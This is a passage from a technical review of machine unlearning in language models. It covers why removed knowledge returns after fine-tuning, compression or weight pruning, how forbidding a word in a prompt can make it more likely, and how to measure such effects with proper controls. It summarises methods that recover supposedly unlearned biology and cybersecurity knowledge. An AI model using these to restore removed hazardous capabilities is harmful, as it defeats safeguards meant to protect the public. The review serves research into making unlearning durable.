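Shared suppression cannot explain everything either. In Yoon and colleagues' experiment, training on questions about the same authors, which were part of the unlearned material, restored fewer names than training on questions about authors the model was supposed to keep. The model's knowledge of those other authors may also have been damaged, since the score for retained authors was so low after ordinary unlearning. If so, training on questions about them repaired that damage as well as providing a match in wording.

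The explanations are therefore more closely related than they look. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes that removed material returns when further training is strongly coupled to it through the weights. A shared topic or a shared phrase could create such coupling. The theory covers knowledge gained in fine-tuning, but not knowledge from the model's original training.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

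Researchers would need to vary topic, wording and damage independently. They could remove a set of invented facts and prepare several groups of harmless facts for further training. Including some groups in the retain set would protect them, while leaving others out would expose them to damage. The explanations then make different predictions:

| Further training on | Topic | Sentence form | Repair |
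|---|---|---|---|
| Same topic, different wording, undamaged | Return | No return | No return |
| Different topic, same wording, undamaged | No return | Return | No return |
| Different topic and wording, but damaged | No return | No return | Return |

Researchers would have to measure the damage before further training, because protecting one group may also protect similar groups. Every group should get the same number of training steps. The original model and a never-trained model should also get the same further training, so that researchers can distinguish recovery from new learning.

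A second comparison could test shared suppression. One copy of the model would unlearn only biology, and another would unlearn biology and cybersecurity together. Both would then train on cybersecurity text. If biology knowledge returned only in the second copy, the joint unlearning would be the cause.

### Return without retraining

Some changes to a model can bring back unlearned material without providing new text to learn from. Hu and colleagues list random changes to the weights and compression among these changes. Compression includes the quantization described earlier.

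Compression can undo unlearning by rounding away small changes to a model's weights. For example, if unlearning changes a weight from 0.52 to 0.54 and compression rounds weights to the nearest tenth, both values become 0.5. Larger changes should survive rounding better, but they are also more likely to damage other knowledge.

Dang and colleagues obtained similar evidence by deleting selected weights from an unlearned model, which raised its biology score from 26.8% to 57.2%. Changing its activations, again without retraining, raised the score to 62.8%. Deleting weights can hardly teach a model biology, so most of the knowledge must have remained in it after unlearning.

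*Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* reports that emphasising the relevant keywords in the prompt was enough to recover much of the supposedly unlearned knowledge.

Later unlearning can also undo earlier unlearning. *CATA* (2026) describes models that unlearned several classes one after another. Accuracy on each class fell sharply when the model unlearned it, but partly recovered by the time the model had unlearned the rest. This could be a problem for any organisation that receives a steady flow of deletion requests.

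In image generators, concepts can return while engineers are still trying to erase them. When Amara and colleagues tried to erase cats while protecting tigers and panthers, cats came back. Protecting the related concepts could have repaired the generator's original concept of cats, but a generator that had never seen a cat might also learn to draw one from tigers, because the two share visual features. A control generator never trained on cats would help separate these explanations here too.

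All of these experiments used research models, so they can't show how often removed material returns in deployed products. The risk seems greatest where companies let customers fine-tune a model on their own data. Yoon and colleagues note that a provider could block training data about the removed topic, but would find it harder to spot harmless data with the same sentence form.

### Models that never had the material

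Leaving unwanted material out of the training data leaves no hidden traces of it in the model, as the never-trained models in these experiments show. Deeb and Roger's never-trained model did not learn the random birthdays from further training. Fazel and colleagues cite Yoon and colleagues' finding that a model retrained without the invented authors regained no knowledge of them from harmless fine-tuning.

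Filtering removes knowledge less completely when the remaining data imply what is missing. In the knowledge graph, a model that had never been trained on the deleted facts still gained between a quarter and a half as much as GraphDPO during further training. Dangerous knowledge is probably more like the graph than like random birthdays, because a capable model can piece some of it together from ordinary science.

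Cost is the main obstacle to retraining a model on filtered data. Fazel and colleagues could retrain one of their models in about four minutes, but Deeb and Roger consider it impractical to filter a large language model's data and repeat its training. Developers also have to filter the data before anyone asks for a removal, unless they are willing to train the model again.

### Methods built to resist relearning

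KAU predicts how later training will change the model, then chooses a deletion that should survive those changes. In a simplified linear version, the share of a change that survives in a given direction is

$$\frac{\sigma}{\lambda + \sigma}$$

Here λ measures how strongly that direction affects the facts in later training, and σ is larger when the later training is brief. Only a tenth of the change survives if λ is nine times σ, but nine-tenths survives if λ is a ninth of σ. KAU therefore favours directions that later training will barely change. The careful removal in the two-item network did the same by leaving *b* unchanged.

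Across three types of embedding, KAU leaked 46 to 63% less than the better of the two existing methods on one collection of facts, and 50 to 82% less on another. It also kept more of the remaining facts. Leakage more than doubled when Fazel and colleagues removed the prediction step, so that step accounts for much of the benefit. When added to GraphDPO, three defences designed for other neural networks reduced its leakage by at most 11%.

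For language models, Sondej and Yang report that CIR left a reduction in accuracy after further training that was over 30 times as large as the best competing method's. The ratio is large partly because little of the competing method's removal survived. Accuracy can't fall by more than 100 points, so that method's lasting reduction must have been about three points or less. CIR also caused much less general disruption, which supports the idea that selective removal lasts longer.

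Claims that an unlearning method resists fine-tuning need testing by people who did not design the method. Deeb and Roger examined RepNoise, which aims to make harmful knowledge hard to restore by fine-tuning. After trying a wide range of training settings, they were able to fine-tune the RepNoise model to the same accuracy as the fine-tuned original model.

*BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) addresses the lack of a stopping point in some unlearning methods. Its method pushes each word's prediction towards uncertainty, but stops once the prediction is uncertain enough. It remained stable through four successive removals of news articles, while the best competing method collapsed. If unlearned material returns because damage to the network is repaired, avoiding excess damage should help, but a method that is stable under repeated removal may not resist relearning.

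### Recovery or rebound?

These results show recovery, but none establishes a rebound above the original model's level. Deeb and Roger gave the original model the same retraining and found that the unlearned model's accuracy came back close to the original's. With RepNoise, accuracy recovered fully.

The highest biology score Dang and colleagues reported after recovery was 64.1%, slightly above the original 63.9%. The difference is about three answers on a test of 1,273 questions.

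The apparent rebound in Fazel and colleagues' results could be a full recovery plus ordinary new learning. Judging from their figures, the original model scored about 0.281 on the deleted facts. The model unlearned with GraphDPO scored higher after further training, at about 0.317. But the never-trained model gained 0.038 from the same training. If the original gained as much, it would reach about 0.319, almost the same as the unlearned model.

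## Experiments in which a model is told not to mention something

Unlike unlearning, an instruction such as "do not mention sheep" leaves a model's weights unchanged. It also adds the word *sheep* to the model's input, and language models tend to repeat words that appeared there recently. Naming the word may therefore make the model more likely to use it, while the ban makes that less likely. An experiment has to separate these effects to show that a ban backfires.

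What it can show depends on the prompt that researchers compare with the ban:

| Comparison prompt | Example | What it would mean if the word were more likely under the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Never names the word | "Write about farm animals." | The user should have left the ban out |
| Names the word without forbidding it | "Write about farm animals. Some farms keep sheep." | Forbidding the word makes it more likely |
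| Asks for the word | "Write about farm animals and mention sheep." | The model does the opposite of what the user asks |

If the model mentions the word more often than it does under the first prompt, that is a rebound, but naming the word may be enough to cause it. Only a comparison with the second prompt isolates the effect of forbidding the word.

### ReboundBench

*Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) introduced ReboundBench, a set of 5,000 prompts. Each prompt gives a topic, forbids one word and continues with up to 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) of distracting text. This text is related to the topic, grammatical but nearly empty of content, or a restatement of what came before. One prompt forbids the word *sheep* and continues with text about cows and pigs.

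Mann and colleagues tested nine open models, from GPT-2 Small to GPT-OSS-20B, and recorded how likely each was to produce the forbidden word next. Their main measure is

$$\Delta = \log_2 p(\text{word after this text}) - \text{average } \log_2 p(\text{word after the longest texts})$$

where "longest" means the top 5% of lengths. A Δ of 1 bit means that the word is twice as likely as it is after the longest texts. They interpret any positive value as rebound.

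By this measure, most models showed rebound right after the instruction. It was strongest with related text and weakest with repetition. GPT-OSS-20B showed minimal or negative rebound, and its Δ averaged 10.7 bits below that of Bloom-560M, a much smaller model.

The trouble is that Δ would also be positive for a word that had just appeared without any ban. Suppose the probabilities were as follows:

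| Prompt | Right after the word appears | After the longest text | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the word without forbidding it | 1 in 64 | 1 in 1,024 | 4 bits |
| Forbids the word | 1 in 128 | 1 in 1,024 | 3 bits |

Here the ban works, halving the word's probability, yet Δ still indicates a rebound of 3 bits. Mann and colleagues treat the word's probability after the longest texts as the model's natural probability for it, because the instruction has the least influence by then. But the influence of having just read the word has also faded by that point.

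Their other results fit this explanation. In eight of the nine models, Δ fell to half its peak within the shortest quarter of the texts, as it would if the effect of a recent mention were wearing off. Δ averages zero for the longest texts by definition, although their abstract states that rebound grows stronger with longer distractors. The stronger effect of related text may also have little to do with the ban. Text about cows and pigs makes *sheep* more likely even without a ban, and the baseline, as they define it, does not separate the three kinds of text.

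Mann and colleagues also define a better measure, which uses a neutral prompt with the same amount of distracting text but no ban:

$$S = \log p(\text{word} \mid \text{neutral prompt}) - \log p(\text{word} \mid \text{ban})$$

A negative S would mean the word is more likely with the instruction than without it. This comparison controls for the length of the text, and it could show whether a user would do better to leave out the ban. It could not show that forbidding the word causes the increase, because the neutral prompt omits both the ban and the word itself. Mann and colleagues describe their findings on rebound in terms of Δ, so the experiment does not establish rebound in either sense.

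GPT-2 Small and several of the other models had not been trained to follow instructions, so there was little reason to expect a ban to work on them. GPT-OSS-20B had been trained to do so, but so had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had a clearly positive Δ.

To look for a mechanism, Mann and colleagues disabled the *attention heads* of Llama-3-8B-Instruct one at a time. Attention heads carry information from earlier words to the current one. Typically, 15 to 20 of the more than 1,000 heads accounted for at least 80% of the effect. The heads that most strongly suppressed the forbidden word were around layers 8 to 13 of 32, and those that most strongly amplified it were in layers 12 to 17.

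This shows that a few heads strongly affect the word's probability in one model. But heads that copy recent words would look like amplifiers whether or not the prompt banned the word. Repeating the test with a prompt that names the word without forbidding it would show whether these heads respond to the ban.

### The same request with and without a ban

*Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* (Castricato, Lile and colleagues, 2024) compares how often a model brings up a topic with and without a ban on mentioning it. The researchers wrote conversations that tended to lead to the topic. When they banned it, they also gave the model an alternative topic to discuss.

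| Model | Mentioned the topic without a ban | Mentioned it with a ban |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes-7B | 33% | 36% |
| OpenHermes-13B | 34% | 34% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 33% | 25% |
| GPT-4 | 33% | 13% |

Only OpenHermes-7B mentioned the topic more often under the ban, and the difference was small. After Castricato and colleagues fine-tuned the model on replies rewritten to avoid a forbidden topic, its rate of mentioning the topic under the ban fell to 17%. Naming the topic in the ban therefore did not make mentioning it unavoidable.

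GPT-OSS-20B, the exception in ReboundBench, also responds to bans in the word game Taboo, where a player describes a target word without using certain related words. *Don't Say It!* (2026) reports that, without its reasoning step, the model avoided those words in 24.7% of descriptions when they were allowed and in 72.2% when they were banned. Reasoning raised the rate under the ban further.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) gives the most detailed evidence, though from a single model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Rana wrote 2,500 questions with an obvious one-word answer, such as what the capital of France is, and asked each with and without an instruction not to use that word. The model used the forbidden word in 5% of samples when the word's probability without the instruction was below 20%, and in 44% when that probability was 80% or more.

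Rana then compared questions where the model's top answer under the ban avoided the forbidden word with those where it did not:

| Word's probability without the ban | Top answer under the ban | Questions | Average change in probability under the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 20% | Avoided the word | 942 | −2 points |
| Below 20% | Used the word | 62 | +41 points |
| 80% or more | Avoided the word | 465 | −90 points |
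| 80% or more | Used the word | 438 | −19 points |

The 41-point rise partly reflects selection, since the 62 questions are in that row because the word became likely under the ban. Combining the rows avoids this selection. Where the word had been very likely, the ban lowered its probability by about 56 points on average. Where it had been unlikely, the average hardly changed, because large rises on a few questions cancelled small falls on the rest.

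The ban raised the word's probability on about one in six of all 2,500 questions. This is good evidence that, for some questions, forbidding a word can make it more likely than not mentioning it would. Rana attributes these rises to the mention of the word, which is plausible, but the experiment did not test this with a prompt that named the word without forbidding it.

The model gave the forbidden word more attention than the words "Do not" in 90% of failures and 93% of successes, so too much attention to the word does not explain the failures. Successes and failures diverged in the last six of the model's 28 layers. When Rana replaced activations there with those from the run without a ban, the word became more likely in successes and less likely in failures. These late layers therefore carry the instruction's effect, whether it makes the word less likely or more likely.

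More recent commercial models also break bans, but counts of violations can be misleading. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) tested whether models could write without using a particular letter. GPT-5.2 failed 493 times, but in 443 of those cases it used the letter while explaining that the task was infeasible. Claude 4.7 Opus failed 146 times, and 72 of these were real attempts at the task that used the letter. These counts do not measure rebound, because they do not show how often the letter would have appeared without a ban.

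### Traces of the forbidden concept inside the model

A model can avoid a word in its answer while still representing the concept internally. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (Ramnauth and Scassellati, 2026) tested this in Llama-3.1-8B with linear probes trained to detect a concept in the model's activations. The researchers used 17 concepts and prompts that mentioned a concept, forbade it or left it out.

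In the model's middle layer, the average probe score was 0.90 for mentioned concepts, 0.83 for forbidden ones and 0.26 for absent ones. These scores come from the positions of the words that name the concept. Ramnauth and Scassellati conclude that a forbidden concept persists inside the model, but that the results fall short of a full white bear effect, which would require forbidden concepts to score higher than mentioned ones.

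Even the persistence of forbidden concepts may be weak evidence about the effect of the ban. The probes already scored 0.80 for both mentioned and forbidden concepts before the first layer had processed anything. At that stage, the activations contain little more than the identity of each word, so the probes could score well just by recognising the concept's name.

The position of the concept's name may also explain an apparent exception. When the probes read only the last token of the prompt, forbidden concepts scored 0.67 in the third layer and mentioned ones 0.37. The sample ban ended with the name ("Do not mention white bear"), while the sample request continued after it ("Include white bear in the description"), so the last token was closer to the name in the ban.

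Ramnauth and Scassellati partly addressed the problem of naming by forbidding a description instead, such as a large white mammal living in arctic regions. They also tested this version on two other models:

| Model | Concept absent | Forbidden by description | Mentioned by name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.14 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 0.13 | 0.54 | 0.71 |

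The order was the same in all three models, so the probes were detecting more than the name. But a description still conveys the concept, so isolating the effect of forbidding it would require a prompt with the same description and no ban.

The paper's figures for attention contain an apparent misprint. The main text gives the average attention to the concept's words as 0.001 under a ban and 0.012 when the prompt asks for the concept, and it reports a difference of −0.002, but those averages differ by −0.011. The appendix gives more precise figures, 0.01189 for the request and −0.00194 for the difference, which imply about 0.010 under the ban. Attention to the forbidden words therefore fell by about 16%, rather than the more than 90% implied by the main text's averages.

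Some individual heads did attend more to the concept when the prompt forbade it. The largest increase was in one head in layer 14, which also responded more to a ban on the concept than to a ban on something unrelated. That second comparison had only seven pairs, and among about 1,000 heads, several would show differences this large by chance. Still, the same head ranked first in both comparisons, which is suggestive.

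The researchers also looked for leakage into related wording. A model told to describe a kitchen without mentioning knives might still write about chopping boards, for example. They scored how similar each answer was in meaning to the concept:

| Prompt | Similarity to the concept | Answers that named it |
|---|---|---|
| Left the concept out | 0.275 | 10.0% |
| Asked for the concept | 0.395 | 48.3% |
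| Forbade the concept | 0.284 | 0% |
| Forbade something unrelated | 0.299 | 12.3% |

In matched pairs, answers under the ban were 0.012 more similar to the concept than answers to prompts that left it out, but 0.012 less similar than answers to prompts that forbade something else. Both differences were statistically significant, so whether the ban seems to cause leakage depends on which prompts it is compared with.

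Neither comparison is quite fair, because the researchers removed answers that named the concept only from the results for the ban, which is also why its rate is 0%. The analysis includes 375 answers for the ban and 408 for each of the other prompts in the table. If all 33 missing answers named the concept, the true rate under the ban was about 8%, only slightly below the 10% for prompts that didn't mention the concept.

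*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar experiment on larger models. Researchers asked Claude models to copy out a sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word, such as *aquariums*. They measured how closely the models' activations matched a pattern associated with that word. The match was weaker when the prompt told the model not to think about the word, but often still stronger than for words the prompt had not mentioned. Once again, the word's presence in the prompt could by itself explain the stronger match.

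### Image generators told to leave something out

Image generators often draw what the prompt forbids, a failure that *Do not think about pink elephant!* (2024) likened to the white bear effect. Recent tests confirm the failure in newer systems, but they mostly compare prompts that forbid something with prompts that request it.

In *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*, Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026) paired prompts such as "an ambulance is on the road" and "there is not an ambulance on the road". Image-recognition models scored how clearly the ambulance appeared in each picture. The sensitivity score is the score for the first prompt's picture minus the score for the second's, so a perfect generator would get 1 and one unaffected by the word "not" would get about 0.

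Three open generators scored at most 0.038. GPT-Image-1.5 and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image did better but scored only about 0.09. The automatic scores probably understate success somewhat, but human judges saw the forbidden content in 87% of the images they checked from two of the open generators.

Image generators almost never drew something when the prompt forbade it but left it out when the prompt requested it. The automatic test found five such cases in about 456,000. It was unlikely to find many, because it counted a case only if the content was nearly absent when requested, which happened about 0.6% of the time. Human judges found 3 cases in 600, which is more convincing evidence. But both results compare forbidding something only with requesting it. Forbidding an ambulance could still make one more likely to appear than never mentioning it.

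*NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) provides a hint that this happens. It tested 11 generators on prompts such as "a red cup" and "a non-red cup", both of which required the cup to appear. For colours, the generators succeeded 85% of the time when the prompt asked for the colour and 31% when it forbade it.

A missing or extra cup would count as a failure under both prompts. Since only 15% of the images failed when the prompt requested a colour, such errors probably explain at most 15 percentage points of the 69% failure rate under the ban. That would leave more than half of the images showing the forbidden colour. It seems unlikely that half of all cups would be red if the prompt did not mention a colour, so naming the colour probably made it more common. Elfatairy and colleagues acknowledge that they would need a prompt that doesn't name the colour to test this, and leave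 it for future work.

### How close the match with people is

In the white bear experiment, rebound means thinking about the bear more after the ban ends. The tests on models count how often the forbidden word appears while the ban is still in effect, so any increase is closer to what psychologists call immediate enhancement. To test for rebound, researchers could lift the ban partway through a conversation and check whether the model then uses the word more often than in a conversation that never had a ban.

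Both tasks name the target, but researchers can easily vary this with a model. Rana suggests forbidding a category, such as all cities, instead of naming Paris, but did not test this. In Ramnauth and Scassellati's experiment, describing the forbidden concept left a weaker trace of it in the model's activations than naming it did, but the model's answers were about equally similar to the concept in both cases. Avoiding the name may therefore affect a model's activations more than its answers.

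Distracting text is a poor substitute for mental load. People are under the load while they suppress the thought of the bear, whereas the text in ReboundBench mainly separates the instruction from the test. Asking a model to satisfy several demands at once would be a closer match. Elfatairy and colleagues did this with image generators, and the best success rate fell from 76% with one requirement to 8% with four. But requests to include something became harder to satisfy too, so the result does not show that load affects forbidden content in particular.

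The comparison group is the easiest part of the human experiments to improve when testing models. Boredom and practice complicate comparisons between groups of people, but a model can start afresh with every prompt. Researchers can therefore compare a prompt that bans mentioning a concept with one that leaves the concept out, one that mentions it neutrally and one that asks the model to mention it. Of these comparisons, studies most often omit the neutral mention, which would require only one more prompt per item.

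## How to measure off-target damage and return

Psychologists compare suppressed items with matched baseline items, and use independent-probe tests to see whether a new cue can retrieve an item when the original cue can't. Researchers can test an unlearned model in much the same way, but with better controls, because they can copy the model and train each copy differently.

A full test uses three models: the original, the unlearned version and a *never-trained control*, which learned from the same data in the same order but without the target material. In the formulas below, *O*, *U* and *N* are the accuracies of these three models, and a plus sign marks accuracy after further training. The subscripts show what the questions are about:

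- *T*: the target, in the original wording
- *T′*: the target, in new wording
- *x*: facts at distance *x* from the target
- *F*: matched facts unrelated to the target
- *G*: general abilities
- *C* and *D*: unrelated facts that the model learned close in time to the target (*C*) or at other times (*D*)

| Measure | Formula | Mistake it prevents | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | $O_T - U_T$ | Assuming that unlearning worked | A broken model also scores low |
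| Rewording gap | $(O_T - U_T) - (O_{T'} - U_{T'})$ | Taking a blocked phrase for lost knowledge | New wording may contain hints |
| Damage at distance *x* | $O_x - U_x$ | Missing a local loss | Depends on how researchers define distance |
| Far damage | $O_F - U_F$ | Blaming a general decline on closeness in meaning | Good matches are hard to find |
| General damage | $O_G - U_G$ | Counting a ruined model as a success | A broad average hides small gaps |
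| Timing damage | $(O_C - U_C) - (O_D - U_D)$ | Missing losses that follow time instead of meaning | Requires a known training order |
| Return | $U_T^+ - U_T$ | Taking hidden knowledge for removed knowledge | Includes new learning |
| Excess return | $(U_T^+ - U_T) - (N_T^+ - N_T)$ | Counting new learning as recovery | Requires a never-trained control |
| Rebound | $U_T^+ - O_T^+$, if positive | Calling any return a rebound | Small differences may be chance |

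A relearning curve plots $U_T^+$ against the number of training steps. It also gives a counterpart to Ebbinghaus's savings. If the unlearned model needs $t_U$ steps to reach a chosen accuracy and the control needs $t_N$, the savings are $1 - t_U/t_N$.

### An invented example

Suppose an engineer unlearns a topic and gets the following results. All the numbers are invented.

| Questions | Original model | Unlearned model |
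|---|---|---|
| Target, original wording | 80% | 30% |
| Target, reworded | 80% | 55% |
| Near neighbours | 78% | 66% |
| Far items | 76% | 75% |

The engineer then trains the unlearned model on neighbouring facts, and its score on the target rises from 30% to 52%. The same training raises a never-trained control's score from 28% to 33%.

Forgetting is 80 − 30 = 50 points. The model lost 25 points on the reworded questions, so the rewording gap is 50 − 25 = 25 points. Near damage is 12 points and far damage is 1, so nearly all of the harm to the neighbours comes from their closeness to the target.

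The return is 52 − 30 = 22 points. The control gained 5 points despite having nothing to recover, so the excess return is 17 points. There is no rebound, since 52% is below the original 80%. Strictly, the engineer should give the original model the same further training, but the finding of no rebound would change only if that training lowered the original model below 52%.

Before the further training, the unlearned model scored 30% and the control 28%, so an engineer who used only the original questions would have concluded that almost none of the unlearned knowledge was left.

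With 100 target questions, the 95% margin of error on the excess return is about 18 points, so an excess return of 17 points could be due to chance. With 400 questions, the margin is about 9 points. These margins apply if the four scores are independent, and giving every model the same questions would usually narrow them.

### Questions about the target

The first step is to check that the model knows the target facts. *Confess What You Know* (2026) reports that collateral damage grew steadily with the share of target facts that the model had never memorised. This is probably because training cannot weaken a fact the model doesn't hold, so it changes other knowledge instead. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, also recommends checking whether the target is present and whether the forget and retain sets overlap.

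Rewording should include translation into other languages, where unlearned facts can survive, and changes of format. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, tried to bring back unlearned biology knowledge by adding an optimised string of text to each question. The model scored 53.9% when it had to pick a letter from A to D, but 26.3% when it had to write out the answer.

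The answer format can also change which method looks better. In another test, Feng and colleagues compared two unlearning methods, and both made answers harder to extract when the model chose a multiple-choice letter. When the model had to write the answer, one method still made extraction harder, but the other tended to make it easier than in the original model. The researchers therefore recommend reporting results for every format.

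Researchers should also read some of the models' answers. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) describes models that scored close to zero on standard measures of remaining knowledge, although their answers still revealed the suppressed content or had degenerated into repeated words.

### Neighbours and unrelated facts

Unrelated facts are a fair baseline only if the model had learned them about as well as the neighbouring facts. Weakly learned material may be more fragile, as the drawings of oboes and bell cotes suggested. Psychologists solve this by rotating word lists, and Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) provide something similar for language models in *Hubble*. They inserted book passages, invented biographies and other texts into the training data, and randomly chose whether each text appeared 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. A researcher can make the model unlearn some of the biographies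 that appeared 64 times and use others from the same group as the baseline.

Researchers still need general exams to detect a ruined model, but these exams can miss "knowledge holes", according to work by Ko and colleagues cited in *PreUnlearn* (2026).

Off-target changes can also be gains. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) reports that when researchers removed some email addresses from the training data and retrained the model, it began to reveal others. They trained five extra models to check that this wasn't random variation. Gains on some facts can cancel out losses on others in an average, so researchers should report the two separately.

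### Facts learned at about the same time

The amnesic shadow is a reason to check unlearned models for losses that depend on timing rather than meaning. This remains untested. The comparison is loose, because the human effect depends on when suppression happens, not on when learning happens. The closest equivalent would be to teach a model new facts just before or after unlearning and check whether it retains them.

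Unlearning might also damage facts learned at the same stage of training as the target. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, trained a small model on six sets of facts, one after another. Simple classifiers applied to its activations could then distinguish facts in the first set from facts in the last with over 90% accuracy. Training the model on one set again moved that set to the "most recent" position, and sometimes moved later sets along with it. Facts learned together therefore share a trace in the model's activations, but this does not show that unlearning some of them would harm the rest.

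To test this, researchers could teach a model invented facts on mixed topics in several stages, then make it unlearn a few facts from one stage. They would compare the damage to unrelated facts from that stage with the damage to equally well-learned facts from the other stages.

The target should come from a different training stage in each run, because the effect of unlearning depends on how recently the model learned the target. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, trained models on the same four datasets in different orders and then unlearned one of them. In 13 of 15 combinations of model and method, unlearning had the least effect when the model had only just learned the material.

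### What the never-trained control adds

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, show that a model can match a control's outputs and still retain a suppressed ability. They trained a small language model on English and Korean, and a control on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the control's outputs until the two behaved almost identically. When they trained both on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster.

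A third network, which started from random weights and copied the same outputs, learned Korean at about the control's speed, so the bilingual model's advantage must have come from something left in its weights. Lee and colleagues tried several learning rates (the size of each training step) and reported the fastest relearning they could produce. This keeps a poorly chosen rate from making an unlearning method look durable.

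The control also shows how much a model can learn from supposedly uninformative training. Feng and colleagues used Phi-1.5, which came out before the TOFU questions existed. Training it on some of the questions clearly improved its answers to others. The set has ten questions about each author, so the model may have learned about some authors from other questions about them. Without a control, a researcher could mistake such gains for recovery.

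Mandal and Gottwald (2025), in *UNO*, divide one gain by the other instead of subtracting:

$$\text{relative return} = \frac{|U_T^+ - U_T|}{|N_T^+ - N_T|}$$

Image generators were made to unlearn a category and then trained on 20 examples of it. For faces labelled male, all four unlearning methods gave ratios between 1.33 and 1.53, so the unlearned models regained the category faster than the control learned it. For the handwritten digit 1, the ratios were between 0 and 0.32. Each figure comes from one run and 128 generated images.

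A ratio below 1 does not prove thorough removal. Gradient ascent scored 0 after damaging the generator so badly that its images were unrecognisable. Ratios are also unstable when the control learns little. In the invented example, the ratio is 22/5 = 4.4. If the control had gained 1 point instead of 5, the ratio would rise to 22, but the excess return only from 17 to 21.

Yu and colleagues raise a more basic objection to using a retrained model as the goal. They prove that, in a simple linear model, two versions trained on the same data in different orders grow further apart as gradient ascent continues, so they cannot both match the same retrained model. The proof does not cover methods that use a retain set. This result is a good reason to train the retrained control in the same data order as the original, but the control can still serve as a baseline for one particular model.

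### Looking for change inside the model

In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (September 2026) proposed a test that examines a model's weights as well as its answers. It uses three bodies of text: the target, adjacent material that the model should keep, and general text.

For each weight $w_i$, they measure how sensitive the model's loss on a body of text is to a small change in that weight:

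$$S_i = \text{average over texts of } \left(\frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial w_i}\right)^2$$

A large value means that the weight matters for predicting such text. They calculate the whole list of sensitivities before unlearning (*S*) and after it (*S′*), and express the change as a percentage:

$$\text{shift} = \frac{\lVert S - S' \rVert}{\lVert S \rVert} \times 100\%$$

The *adjacency gap* is the shift for target text minus the shift for adjacent text. A positive gap means unlearning changed how the model handles target text more than how it handles adjacent text.

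Ataee and Triantafillou then trained the unlearned models on 50 documents from the forget set to see how much accuracy came back. The table shows four of the methods they applied to Llama-3.1-8B, with accuracy averaged over biology and cybersecurity questions. DPO trains a model to prefer other answers over the unwanted ones. ATU barely changed this model.

| Method | Shift: target text | Shift: adjacent text | Shift: general text | Target accuracy lost (points) | Regained (points) | General accuracy before relearning |
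|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATU | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.2% | 0.1 | 0.3 | 65.7% |
| RMU | 7.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 27.6 | 27.4 | 64.7% |
| DPO | 7.6% | 17.8% | 0.2% | 5.3 | 5.9 | 64.1% |
| Gradient ascent | 4.2% | 6.9% | 15.3% | 31.4 | 0.0 | 26.8% |

Gradient ascent, which appears to be the most durable method, reduced general accuracy from the original model's 65.7% almost to the level of guessing (last column). Models treated with two other methods also regained almost nothing, and their general accuracy had collapsed in the same way. But collapse doesn't always prevent recovery. A Zephyr-7B model regained 16.5 points after gradient ascent had wrecked it.

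Across 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, a larger shift on target text went with more recovery (Spearman rank correlation 0.65, *p* = 0.030). This correlation is weaker evidence about durability than it seems. Three of the methods had hardly changed the model, so those versions had little to regain. The five versions that were changed but not wrecked regained 95% to 111% of what they had lost, so the amount recovered mostly reflects how much had been removed. Among those five, a larger shift did not go with more recovery.

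Ataee and Triantafillou did not include a never-trained control, so some of the gain could be new learning. The ATU model offers a rough check. It answered only 44% of the cybersecurity questions correctly, so it had plenty of room to improve, but the same 50 documents did not help it. This suggests that most of the gain in the other models was probably recovery.

The shift also doesn't match the results of ordinary tests of adjacent knowledge. DPO had a large shift on adjacent text but lost little accuracy there, and across 12 methods the adjacency gap was almost uncorrelated with the equivalent gap in accuracy (*r* = −0.13). Either the shift reflects damage that the tests don't detect, or much of the shift is harmless.

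Small samples make this hard to settle. The RMU model scored 60% and the ATU model 75% on a set of apparently only 40 adjacent biology questions, but on a larger set of 310 questions they scored 61% and 64%. The shift may help researchers choose which models to test more thoroughly, but it does not replace those tests.

### What common benchmarks leave out

Many standard tests train a model on new material and then unlearn it, so the model from before that training can serve as a control. But Deeb and Roger's results suggest that knowledge from original training may be harder to remove. Ataee and Triantafillou found that unlearning TOFU's invented authors usually left almost no trace in their measure of the weights, which makes TOFU a poor stand-in for removing a broad subject such as dangerous biology.

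*FAME* (2025) points out that the main benchmarks use only English, and that TOFU requires a model to forget everything about a person at once. It also cites Thaker and colleagues, who call existing benchmarks weak measures of progress because small changes that link the forget and retain material can alter the results. BLUR, for example, puts a question about the forget material and a question about the retain material in the same prompt.

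Most of the experiments described earlier involved a single removal request. Because later requests can undo earlier ones, researchers should repeat all the measurements after each request, including those for the first target. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* adds that researchers have no common evaluation standard, so results from different papers are hard to compare.

### Which neighbours should the model lose?

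Some concepts close to the target are also part of it. A model that has unlearned how to make a bioweapon should still know about medical treatments, but Hu and colleagues point out that a question about Botox for migraines is hard to classify because Botox is also a potent toxin.

Ataee and Triantafillou propose that no question in the adjacent set should need information someone has asked to remove. People have to decide which questions qualify from the wording of the request, because no measurement of the model can settle it. They should decide before unlearning, because afterwards they would be tempted to classify any awkward loss as intended. They can score disputed questions as a separate group.

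A never-trained control also helps here. A model that had never read about anthrax would probably score a little lower on questions about other bacteria, so that loss is a natural consequence of removal. The unnecessary damage at distance *x* is therefore $N_x - U_x$, the amount by which the unlearned model scores below the control.

### How should researchers define distance?

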